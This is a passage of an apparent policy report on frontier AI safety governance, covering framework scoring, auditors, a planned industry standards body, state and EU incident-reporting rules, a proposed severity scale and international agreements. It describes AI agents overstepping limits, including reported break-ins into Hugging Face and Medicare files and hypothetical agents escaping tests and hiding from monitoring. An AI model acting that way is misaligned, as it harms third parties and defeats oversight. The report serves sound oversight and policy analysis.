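Four of the questions are about whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares with governments, whether it has a forum or other mechanism for sharing, and whether that forum shares information about risks. A public search is a poor way to answer them. A company that privately warned a government about a dangerous model would get no credit unless it said so publicly, while forum membership is easy to document even if the member rarely shares anything. The study also ends three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. Its scores therefore measure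 what companies can show they have done, and a zero does not prove that a company broke its commitment.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and require public evidence. A company could, for example, publish a report six months after making a commitment. In a sharing scheme, each company could state how many notices it had sent and how long it took to send them, without revealing their contents.

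*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assesses how much the companies have promised. It grades 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

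Governance, which includes transparency, had the widest gap. The median score was 20 per cent, but a framework combining the best existing practices would score 75. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The grades cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly. But the study also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, and with wording like that, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise.

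California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies reason both to follow their frameworks and to word them loosely. A standard list of required contents, including when the company must notify others, would leave them less room for loose wording.

Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026, two months after its framework received the highest grade, Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with narrower promises to delay. Someone checking its conduct against the revised framework would find no broken promise.

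A sharing agreement could fail if a member withdrew just before its new model reached a reportable level. The agreement should therefore require several months' notice before a member leaves, and the member's duties should continue for any model it is already training.

### Evaluators inside companies and outside auditors

Amodei's essay also proposed that independent evaluators check companies' claims from inside each developer, with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether staff followed safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and assess the models themselves. Holland & Knight names METR as the kind of organisation he had in mind. Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This part of the proposal requires no agreement between competitors.

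Embedded evaluators could catch omissions in firms' written reports. If Alder had reported only the score its model got without the debugging tool, its notice would have been true, but the government would have thought the model was below the agreed level. An evaluator who could read Alder's test records would have seen both scores.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. But those supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to be there. An AI company that invited evaluators in could ask them to leave, so they might soften their criticism to keep their access. The contract should at least let evaluators tell a government institute, without the company's approval, if they believe a safety report is misleading. It should also forbid them to pass one developer's commercial secrets to another.

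The White House Accord instead requires an external auditor to assess whether a company's safety controls work. It does not say what the auditor must test or who is qualified to do it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence is an advantage, because it avoids the usual problems of licensing. It also argues that the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises.

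The threat of FTC action may help when a promise is specific, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date. It helps much less with a promise of "robust" controls. A company that chooses its own auditor can also pick the least demanding one. Accreditation could limit this by requiring auditors to show that they are competent and have no financial stake in the result, but only if the accrediting body is also independent.

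### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), whose tasks would include accrediting auditors. Stan (2026) wrote on 28 September, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. An unreliable website has since claimed that SAFA has launched, but SAFA is best regarded as a plan until the companies or a reputable news organisation confirm otherwise.

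The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

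Besides accrediting auditors, SAFA would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This guidance would come close to harmonising the frameworks if it gave every company the same interpretation of a threshold and the same test for it.

SAFA's founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement CAISI's work. If SAFA did this using different tests and settings, a model could get two results that nobody could compare.

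SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. SAFA would start with no government oversight, and a member that disliked a finding could presumably leave. SAFA's founders had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

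The 1993 joint-research law might give SAFA some protection, since it also covers standards bodies while they develop standards. To qualify, a body must follow open procedures and balance the interests of those affected, which may be difficult for one founded by three competitors. Even if SAFA qualified, the law would protect SAFA itself but not the companies that take part.

### Whether the industry should regulate itself

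People who build advanced models know which tests are out of date and which settings bring out a model's abilities. They could agree on a report format in months and, without waiting for a legislature, change it when a new kind of model made it obsolete. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that industry insiders told The Information that CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most complex systems properly. The insiders have an interest in saying so, and a bigger budget for CAISI would also solve the problem. But no government body is likely to have that budget before SAFA's planned launch.

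Critics usually object that companies will write rules they already meet. SAFA's founders would have to set the level low enough that their own next models needed expensive safeguards, and they could easily find technical reasons to set it a little higher. A weak minimum might even do harm, because a company could show its certificate to legislators considering something stricter. 李 cites a person involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work who doubts that another organisation will solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

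Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models have a different complaint, which is that they might have to follow rules written by their competitors. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be among the first companies SAFA assessed, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour, for example, a company that sells access through its own servers could comply, but one that had published its weights could not.

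Such a rule might still be right, since nobody can recall published weights and open release probably increases some risks. But three companies that mainly sell access to closed models should not decide this alone. The cost of audits is easier to deal with. A full audit would take a larger share of a small developer's budget, so SAFA could limit full audits to models that a cheap first test showed were near a dangerous level. Most small developers would then pay very little.

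Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. His approach would avoid the competition-law problem and the danger that large companies will shut out small ones, but it would leave the frameworks as hard to compare as they are now.

The compromise suggested earlier for the capability list would work better here too. The industry would write the test methods and report forms, while governments would approve the minimum, decide which developers it applied to and penalise false reports. SAFA could begin the technical work before a law is passed, provided it gave independent experts and open-model developers a real vote on the standards. It would still need government backing to act against a company that refused to join.

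## Classifying incidents and sending warnings

To write its planned rules for reporting safety incidents, SAFA would have to decide which events count, how to grade them, whether to include near misses, when a company's deadline starts, and who receives the report. California, New York and the EU have already answered most of these questions, but their answers differ so much that a company may have to report an event to the EU but not to California.

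### What the laws require

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, roughly on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.
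- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories of incident. In both states, every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, including developers with revenue below $500 million. But New York can fine only the large developers for failing to report, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

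The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires companies to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories.

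| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, as one way to meet the AI Act's duty |
| What counts | The four kinds of event listed above | The same four | The harms in the AI Act, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Near misses | Only when a model deceives its developer | Same as California | Not on their own, but later reports include related near misses |
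| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Deadline runs from | The developer's discovery of the incident | The developer's decision that an incident has occurred, or the point when it knows enough to reasonably believe so | The moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
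| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if life is in danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with the same exception | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

CSIS gives a single 72-hour limit for New York, but New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also contains the 24-hour rule.

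The EU deadlines do not rank incidents by severity. A company has ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition does not rank the harms either.

### Events that only one law covers

Suppose someone dies after following a chatbot's bad advice about combining medicines. A company that has signed the Code must report this within ten days of learning that its model was involved. California requires no report, because nobody stole the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic level.

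An incident can also be reportable in California but not under the Code. Suppose Alder's model, during routine work inside the company, hides its activity from the monitoring software well enough to show that it could evade control in a far more dangerous situation. Alder's staff notice before the model does any harm. California would require Alder to report this within 15 days. Under the Code it is a near miss, so Alder might have to update its model report but would not have to file an incident report.

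The EU rules are least clear about break-ins, and OpenAI's agents carried out two in the summer of 2026. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail. A company whose agent broke into another firm's systems without doing serious harm could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle this, because it concerns the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025)).

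The Act's explanatory text refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu), so the company would find it harder to argue that the event did not count because the model was still in testing.

### When the deadline starts

Suppose one of Alder's agents escapes during a test and breaks into a hospital's computers, which delays treatment and injures a patient. All three sets of rules cover this event, and the danger is over by the time Alder hears of it. On 1 March Alder's engineers see network traffic they cannot explain. On 3 March their records suggest that the agent was responsible, and on 10 March they confirm it.

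Alder's report would be due in New York by 6 March and in the EU by 8 March. In California, the deadline would be 18 March if Alder "discovered" the incident when it first suspected its agent. Alder could argue that it discovered the incident only when it was sure, which would give it until 25 March.

New York's wording is the best of the three on this point because a company cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But a company that never looks at its records never forms a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so no deadline starts. None of the three rules starts the deadline on the day a careful company would have noticed the incident.

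### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, according to its August technical report.

OpenAI could not have sent a warning during the attack under any reporting rule, because it did not know that its agents were responsible. Any early warning had to come from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face noticed the attack before 16 July, it could have alerted developers privately while preparing its public statement.

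A shared channel would have been most likely to help between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face could have sent the times and technical traces of the attack to every company that runs advanced agents, with a label such as "AI agent suspected, source unknown". Each company would then have had to check its records and reply within a day. OpenAI might have identified its agents up to four days sooner. However, the traces may not have been enough to identify them, and OpenAI may already have been searching.

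California's existing channel would have been a poor substitute. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites incident reports from the public as well as developers, so Hugging Face could have filed one. But a report has to explain why the event is a critical safety incident, which is hard for a victim that doesn't know whether a frontier model was involved. Cal OES may pass reports to other parts of government, but the law doesn't require it to warn anyone.

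None of the three sets of rules requires a company to tell other developers how its containment failed, because they cover only incident reporting. If the break-in counted as a serious incident in the EU, the Code's deadline for telling the AI Office was 25 July. California's deadline would have been 4 August, but the state's definition of a reportable incident probably didn't cover the break-in. Because the break-in is not known to have hurt anyone, California would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

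### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew. A warning channel could not have shortened that period by itself, because OpenAI had nothing to report yet. The remaining delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. With a five-day deadline, the government would have heard between 5 and 35 days sooner. A 15-day deadline would have made a difference only if OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August.

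Even a short deadline does not help if the report goes to the wrong place. California's office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's law, which was not yet in force, refers more broadly to "other governmental entities". The EU's rules would send the report to European authorities. A channel between two governments, like the one the United States and China plan for AI incidents, would not have reached Australia either. The simplest remedy is to require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system directly, whatever country it is in, and to send a copy to that country's government.

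A common severity level would have been little help to Australian officials in deciding what to do. They needed to know which files the agent had opened, and whether it had copied or changed any of them.

OpenAI could have shortened the first delay only by finding the event sooner. By 20 July it knew that its agents could get into outside systems during a test. If the rules had required it to search older records after such a discovery, it might have found the June access before the end of July, provided the records still existed. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten, so the Commission wants companies to track them before anything goes wrong. Companies that follow the Code keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

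### How the nuclear industry grades events

Countries faced a similar classification problem with nuclear accidents. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to create the International Nuclear Event Scale, which drew on scales that France and Japan already used. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one before. Events with no safety significance are rated 0.

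The country where an event happens rates it using a common manual, based on the effects on people and the environment, the loss of barriers or control inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems that should prevent an accident. The last criterion lets countries rate near misses. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled safety systems but released no radiation outside the plant. It was rated 3, the highest level an event can reach through failed safety systems alone.

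The Fukushima accident of March 2011 exposed two weaknesses in how nuclear accidents are rated on the international scale: early ratings rely on incomplete measurements, and the government that rates an accident also has to answer for it. Japan rated the accident a provisional 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7, the highest level, on 12 April. France's nuclear regulator had publicly rated it 6 on 15 March. Some of the delay was unavoidable because nobody could yet measure the full release. But a government that has to answer for an accident also has a reason to choose the lower number while the facts are unclear.

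The scale's other weakness is that its top level can include accidents of very different sizes. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both level 7, although Japanese regulators estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation. In 2011, the geophysicist David Smythe proposed replacing the levels with a magnitude calculated from the amount released, as seismologists do for earthquakes.

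Under a separate treaty, agreed after Chernobyl, a government must notify other countries at once if an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border, without waiting for a rating. An AI scheme should also separate warnings from ratings, since a company can warn others that its agent is in someone else's network long before anyone knows how much damage the agent has done.

### A possible scale for AI incidents

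Governments have not agreed on a scale like this for AI, though the Paris Call of November 2026 addresses incident classification. The following levels are only an illustration, and would apply both to models acting on their own and to people misusing them.

1. A model or user gets past one safeguard, but another stops them before they affect anyone outside the company.
2. They enter an outside system without permission, with no known serious harm.
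3. They cause serious but limited harm, such as stealing health records or halting a company's work for days.
4. They cause a death or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.
5. They cause harm on the scale of California's catastrophic-risk definition.

Both OpenAI cases would have started at level 2. The Medicare case would move to level 3 if investigators found that the agent had copied health records. The hospital example would have been level 1 if Alder's staff had noticed the agent before it left the test system.

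These levels are harder to apply consistently than the nuclear ones, because AI incidents have no common unit like the amount of radiation released. Two officials could reasonably disagree about whether an incident that halts a company's work is serious. Reports should therefore give the number of people affected and a rough cost beside the level. These figures would also help distinguish between two events at level 5.

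The developer could propose the first rating, but a government institute should confirm it, and the victim should be able to dispute it. Otherwise a company in OpenAI's position would rate its own failure, as Japan did.

### Too many reports or reports that come too late

The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the definition of an incident is too broad, officials will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. If the definition is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports will not be comparable. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing.

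Suppose, to use invented figures, that six developers each run a million agent tasks a month. In one task in 10,000, an agent gets past a safeguard, and one in a hundred of those agents reaches an outside system. If companies had to report every such event immediately, officials would receive 600 notices a month, or 7,200 a year, far more than the 1,000 that the coordinator proposed by O'Brien and colleagues could handle. If only events that reached an outside system (level 2 and above) required immediate notice, officials would receive 72 a year, and companies could report the rest in quarterly summaries.

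Requiring every company to send a summary of its level 1 events seems better than leaving near misses entirely to voluntary sharing. A company whose level 1 events tripled in three months would have a serious problem, but its managers might prefer not to mention it. A mandatory summary would show the increase without officials having to read a notice for each event.

The Forum also objects to short deadlines. If a company has to explain the cause of an incident within days, it will guess or miss the deadline. This is a good argument against demanding a full analysis at once but a weak one against demanding any report. The EU avoids most of the problem by leaving the root cause to later reports. A company can also send an incomplete first report, as long as it records what it does not yet know.

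The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, one would expect the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Officials who mistake a first guess for a final conclusion could warn the wrong companies.

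A company may also delay reporting an incident because it fears the report will be used against it. The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which removes another reason to delay.

For level 2 and above, late reports are probably more dangerous than false alarms. If Hugging Face had warned six developers and five found nothing, each of the five would have lost perhaps a day of a few engineers' time. A late warning could leave an agent running in someone else's systems for a day or longer. Delay is less dangerous at level 1, because no outsider needs to act and the company can take time to find the cause.

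Frequent false alarms would still do harm, because engineers would stop taking the notices seriously. The office that runs the channel should therefore record the share of notices that turn out to be wrong and adjust the definitions if it is too high. California must publish anonymised information about its incident reports every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. The office could use this information when adjusting the definitions, but so few developers are covered that state officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

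## Arrangements between countries so far

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Call comes closest to an international information-exchange regime, because it covers evaluation, reporting formats and early warning in one text that both states and developers signed. But neither the United States nor China signed it, and it leaves the details for later. An OECD questionnaire, a network of government institutes, several Chinese frameworks and a US–China channel fill some of the gaps.

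### Who signed the Paris Call

The published lists of signatories differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published that evening, still gives the six-state list.

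The longer list is probably right. According to ABC Color, the French presidency said that leaders from eight other countries attended, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list.

Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list has a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil-society bodies, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Call is still open to new signatories.

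The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian text omits the word, perhaps because it came from an earlier draft.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. No Chinese company signed, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The Call therefore covers fewer of the leading developers than the Seoul text did, even though its requests to governments are more demanding.

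### What the signatories promised

The Call has three parts. Its signatories "commit" or "agree" to some actions, but only "recognize" that others would be useful.

| Part of the Call | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise or may explore |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The part the network of government institutes can play in making results comparable |
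| Responsibility and accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will also disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and be able to shut down models they control | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage; the risk that people will strip safeguards from open models |
| Information sharing and early warning | Share information, report and run early-warning systems, with no details given. Governments will also offer whistleblowers secure channels | The value of a common incident classification and of timely notices; whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |

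The common framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. These are close to the three domains on which the Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus, so the signatories should be able to agree on a list of risks fairly quickly. Agreeing on thresholds is harder, and the Call mentions common standards, tools and methods but no shared threshold. Companies A and B in the earlier example might therefore use the same biology test without B having to lower its threshold.

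The promise to use a standard format is the most useful one for comparing companies. Global News suggests the format could clarify the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own models. If OpenAI and Mistral both filled in a report like the invented one for Heron, a reader could see whether their models had the same tools and token limits.

The Call does not define "non-sensitive", and a company with an alarming result has the strongest incentive to call it sensitive. The signatories could reduce this problem by requiring an entry for every evaluation, with any withheld fields marked. Readers would then know that a result existed, and a government institute could check whether the company had a good reason to withhold it.

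It is also unclear what will go into the repository. The Call says it "could" hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Tools would help testers, but outsiders need the results to compare models.

The part on accountability contains the strictest language. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But this promise applies only where a national authority has set or recognised a standard, so a company could keep it while having demanding duties in one country and none in another.

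The developers' promise on outside testing is weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways that fit existing practices and arrangements. A company that lets outsiders see very little today could say it was following its existing practice.

Their promise to be able to shut down models is firmer, and it covers training and internal use as well as released products. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, so it cannot cover copies of a model whose weights the developer has published. The Call acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but does not say what developers should do about it.

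Press accounts sometimes make the governments' promises sound stronger than they are. In the text published by Government.nl, policymakers recognise the need for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. ABC Color reports this as a commitment to clarify liability.

### Early warning under the Call

The third part names all three routes for exchanging information described earlier. It also covers more than incidents, as signatories recognise the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could well include a model reaching a dangerous capability level before anyone has misused it.

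Alder's notice that its model could turn software flaws into working attacks would probably be such a signal. But if Alder's government had signed the Call and then kept the notice to itself, it would not clearly have broken a promise, because it had committed to sharing information in general and had only recognised the value of sharing this kind.

The Call describes rapid alert systems as essential and says they should build on existing arrangements for responding to incidents. It doesn't say who would run them or how quickly warnings must be sent. The signatories would have to agree on both, and on how to classify incidents, before engineers in one country could use these systems to warn engineers in another.

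Governments could start exchanging information by each naming one contact point and agreeing on a short form for urgent notices. They might not need a new organisation for this. The signatories have agreed only to explore a cooperation mechanism, which would become more useful once there were enough notices to compare.

### Criticism of the Call and what followed

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power. She also notes that there are no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit doubts how much the commitments can achieve without the United States and China.

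The French presidency presents the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That is progress, because at Seoul the companies and governments made their promises in separate texts, but it does not resolve the complaint about enforcement.

The Paris Call's lack of a timetable may be a bigger weakness than its lack of penalties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the presidency's communiqué gave neither. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, but they set a deadline for publishing a framework, so METR could count the signatories that met it. No such count is possible for the Paris Call, because a signatory that has published nothing after two years can say it is still working on the format. Even a date for the first standard reports would make the Call much easier to enforce through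 public pressure.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the presidency could be a way to bring the reporting format to the two most important absent countries. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states might take different approaches to overseeing models. Her position is compatible with a shared test and a shared report, but harder to reconcile with a common minimum that every government enforces.

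The EU's leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit devoted to AI. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) describes a meeting largely about adoption and investment, at which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe needed to invest €500 billion or more for technological sovereignty. The leaders also heard from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Estonia and Finland called for EU action on AI's risks. The summit suggests that safety will have to compete for governments' attention, although it was not a follow-up to the Paris Call.

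On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had not signed at the time of that report. The Paris Call cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima Process as part of its groundwork.

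### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima Process already has a working system for publishing companies' answers to the same questions, which the Paris Call still needs. The G7 countries began the process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework that developers can use to show how they apply the code.

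The questionnaire's seven parts cover how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, how it manages risks and protects its systems, what it discloses about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work serves wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers online.

Answers from the first 20 organisations appeared in April 2025. The organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Google's participation is useful because the company did not sign the Paris Call.

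The answers are easy to read side by side but hard to compare. For example, a company can fully answer the question about how it defines and classifies AI risks by describing only its own risk levels.

The questionnaire also asks about an organisation's general practices, so an answer can stay accurate even as the company releases several much more capable models. A reader can learn that a company uses outside testers, but not what those testers found in the latest model. The answers are also self-reported.

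This framework would still be a sensible place for the Paris Call's standard reports. Companies could keep their general answers and attach a test report for each major model, with results matched to a common capability taxonomy. The OECD would only have to check that every field contained an answer or a reason for leaving it blank, not judge whether a model was safe.

### The network of government institutes

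The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, could supply the test methods behind such reports. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Francisco in November 2024 and called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

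The network's members compare methods, publish guidance and run the joint exercises described earlier. The signatories of the Paris Call want to use this work to make evaluation results comparable across regions.

The network is well placed for that because its founders include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. If CAISI adopted the same report template as UK AISI and Japan's institute, much of the Paris Call's format could spread to American models without the US government signing anything. The network also includes governments, such as Kenya's, that many international agreements on advanced AI would otherwise reach late.

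The network cannot oblige a company to provide a model or tell a government what to do with a result. Its members depend on their own national laws and agreements for access to models. A member with no frontier developers at home may see only open-weight models and whatever foreign companies choose to show it. China is not a founding member, so the network's methods will not become common to the whole industry unless Chinese testers adopt them separately.

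### Chinese commitments and frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for safety, including by having teams try to break them, to protect data and infrastructure, to be more open about their models, and to support research on frontier safety.

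These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments on testing and transparency. The main difference is that the Chinese text does not include a commitment to set thresholds beyond which a company will not develop or deploy a model. A company could keep every promise in it without having a safety framework that could be compared with OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

The closest Chinese equivalent to those documents is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and development or deployment should halt if it crosses the red line. The yellow line serves roughly the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert threshold, but crossing it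 leads to more definite restrictions.

The laboratory also tested models against the framework in seven areas, which match most of the categories in Western frameworks:

| Area in the Shanghai tests | Nearest Western category |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without the last two |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Automated AI research |
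| Strategic deception and scheming | Loss of control |
| Self-replication | Loss of control, or autonomy in older frameworks |
| Collusion between AI systems | No separate threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code and at Google DeepMind; OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 |

The laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them in biology and chemistry. None had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. The models are well over a year old, so these results are of little use for judging current risks. The method is more relevant because a single tester applied the same lines to models from both Chinese and American companies, which Western companies' own frameworks do not do.

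Frameworks with matching categories may still set their thresholds at different levels. To find out, the Shanghai laboratory and a Western institute would have to test the same model and see whether they placed it at corresponding levels. They could use an older open-weight model, which both can run on their own computers without asking its developer for access or sharing anything secret.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official standards and cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025, covers loss of control over advanced AI and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also covers many ordinary risks, such as harmful content, data leaks and biased decisions. A Western company could match its weapons and loss-of-control thresholds to parts of this framework. But it would find no equivalent of capability levels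 such as OpenAI's, which depend on what the model can do, because the framework grades risks partly by where and how widely people use a system.

A common taxonomy could therefore begin with the dangers that appear in both countries' documents: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Without thresholds from Chinese companies, it could do little more than align the names of these dangers.

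### The US–China channel

The United States and China have begun to set up direct communication between their governments on AI. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place on time, or whether either government has used the channel.

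The channel could give the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, a way to warn each other, which the Paris Call lacks. It would be most useful when officials needed to find out quickly whether an attack was deliberate. If one of Alder's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an American state operation. A message within hours, with the agent's technical traces and confirmation that Alder was shutting it down, could prevent a dangerous response.

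The US government could send that message only if it knew what had happened. No current federal law clearly requires Alder to report the escape, and a report to California might not reach Washington in time. The Chinese government would need similar reports from its own developers. The channel therefore depends on each country's reporting rules at least as much as on the agreement between them.

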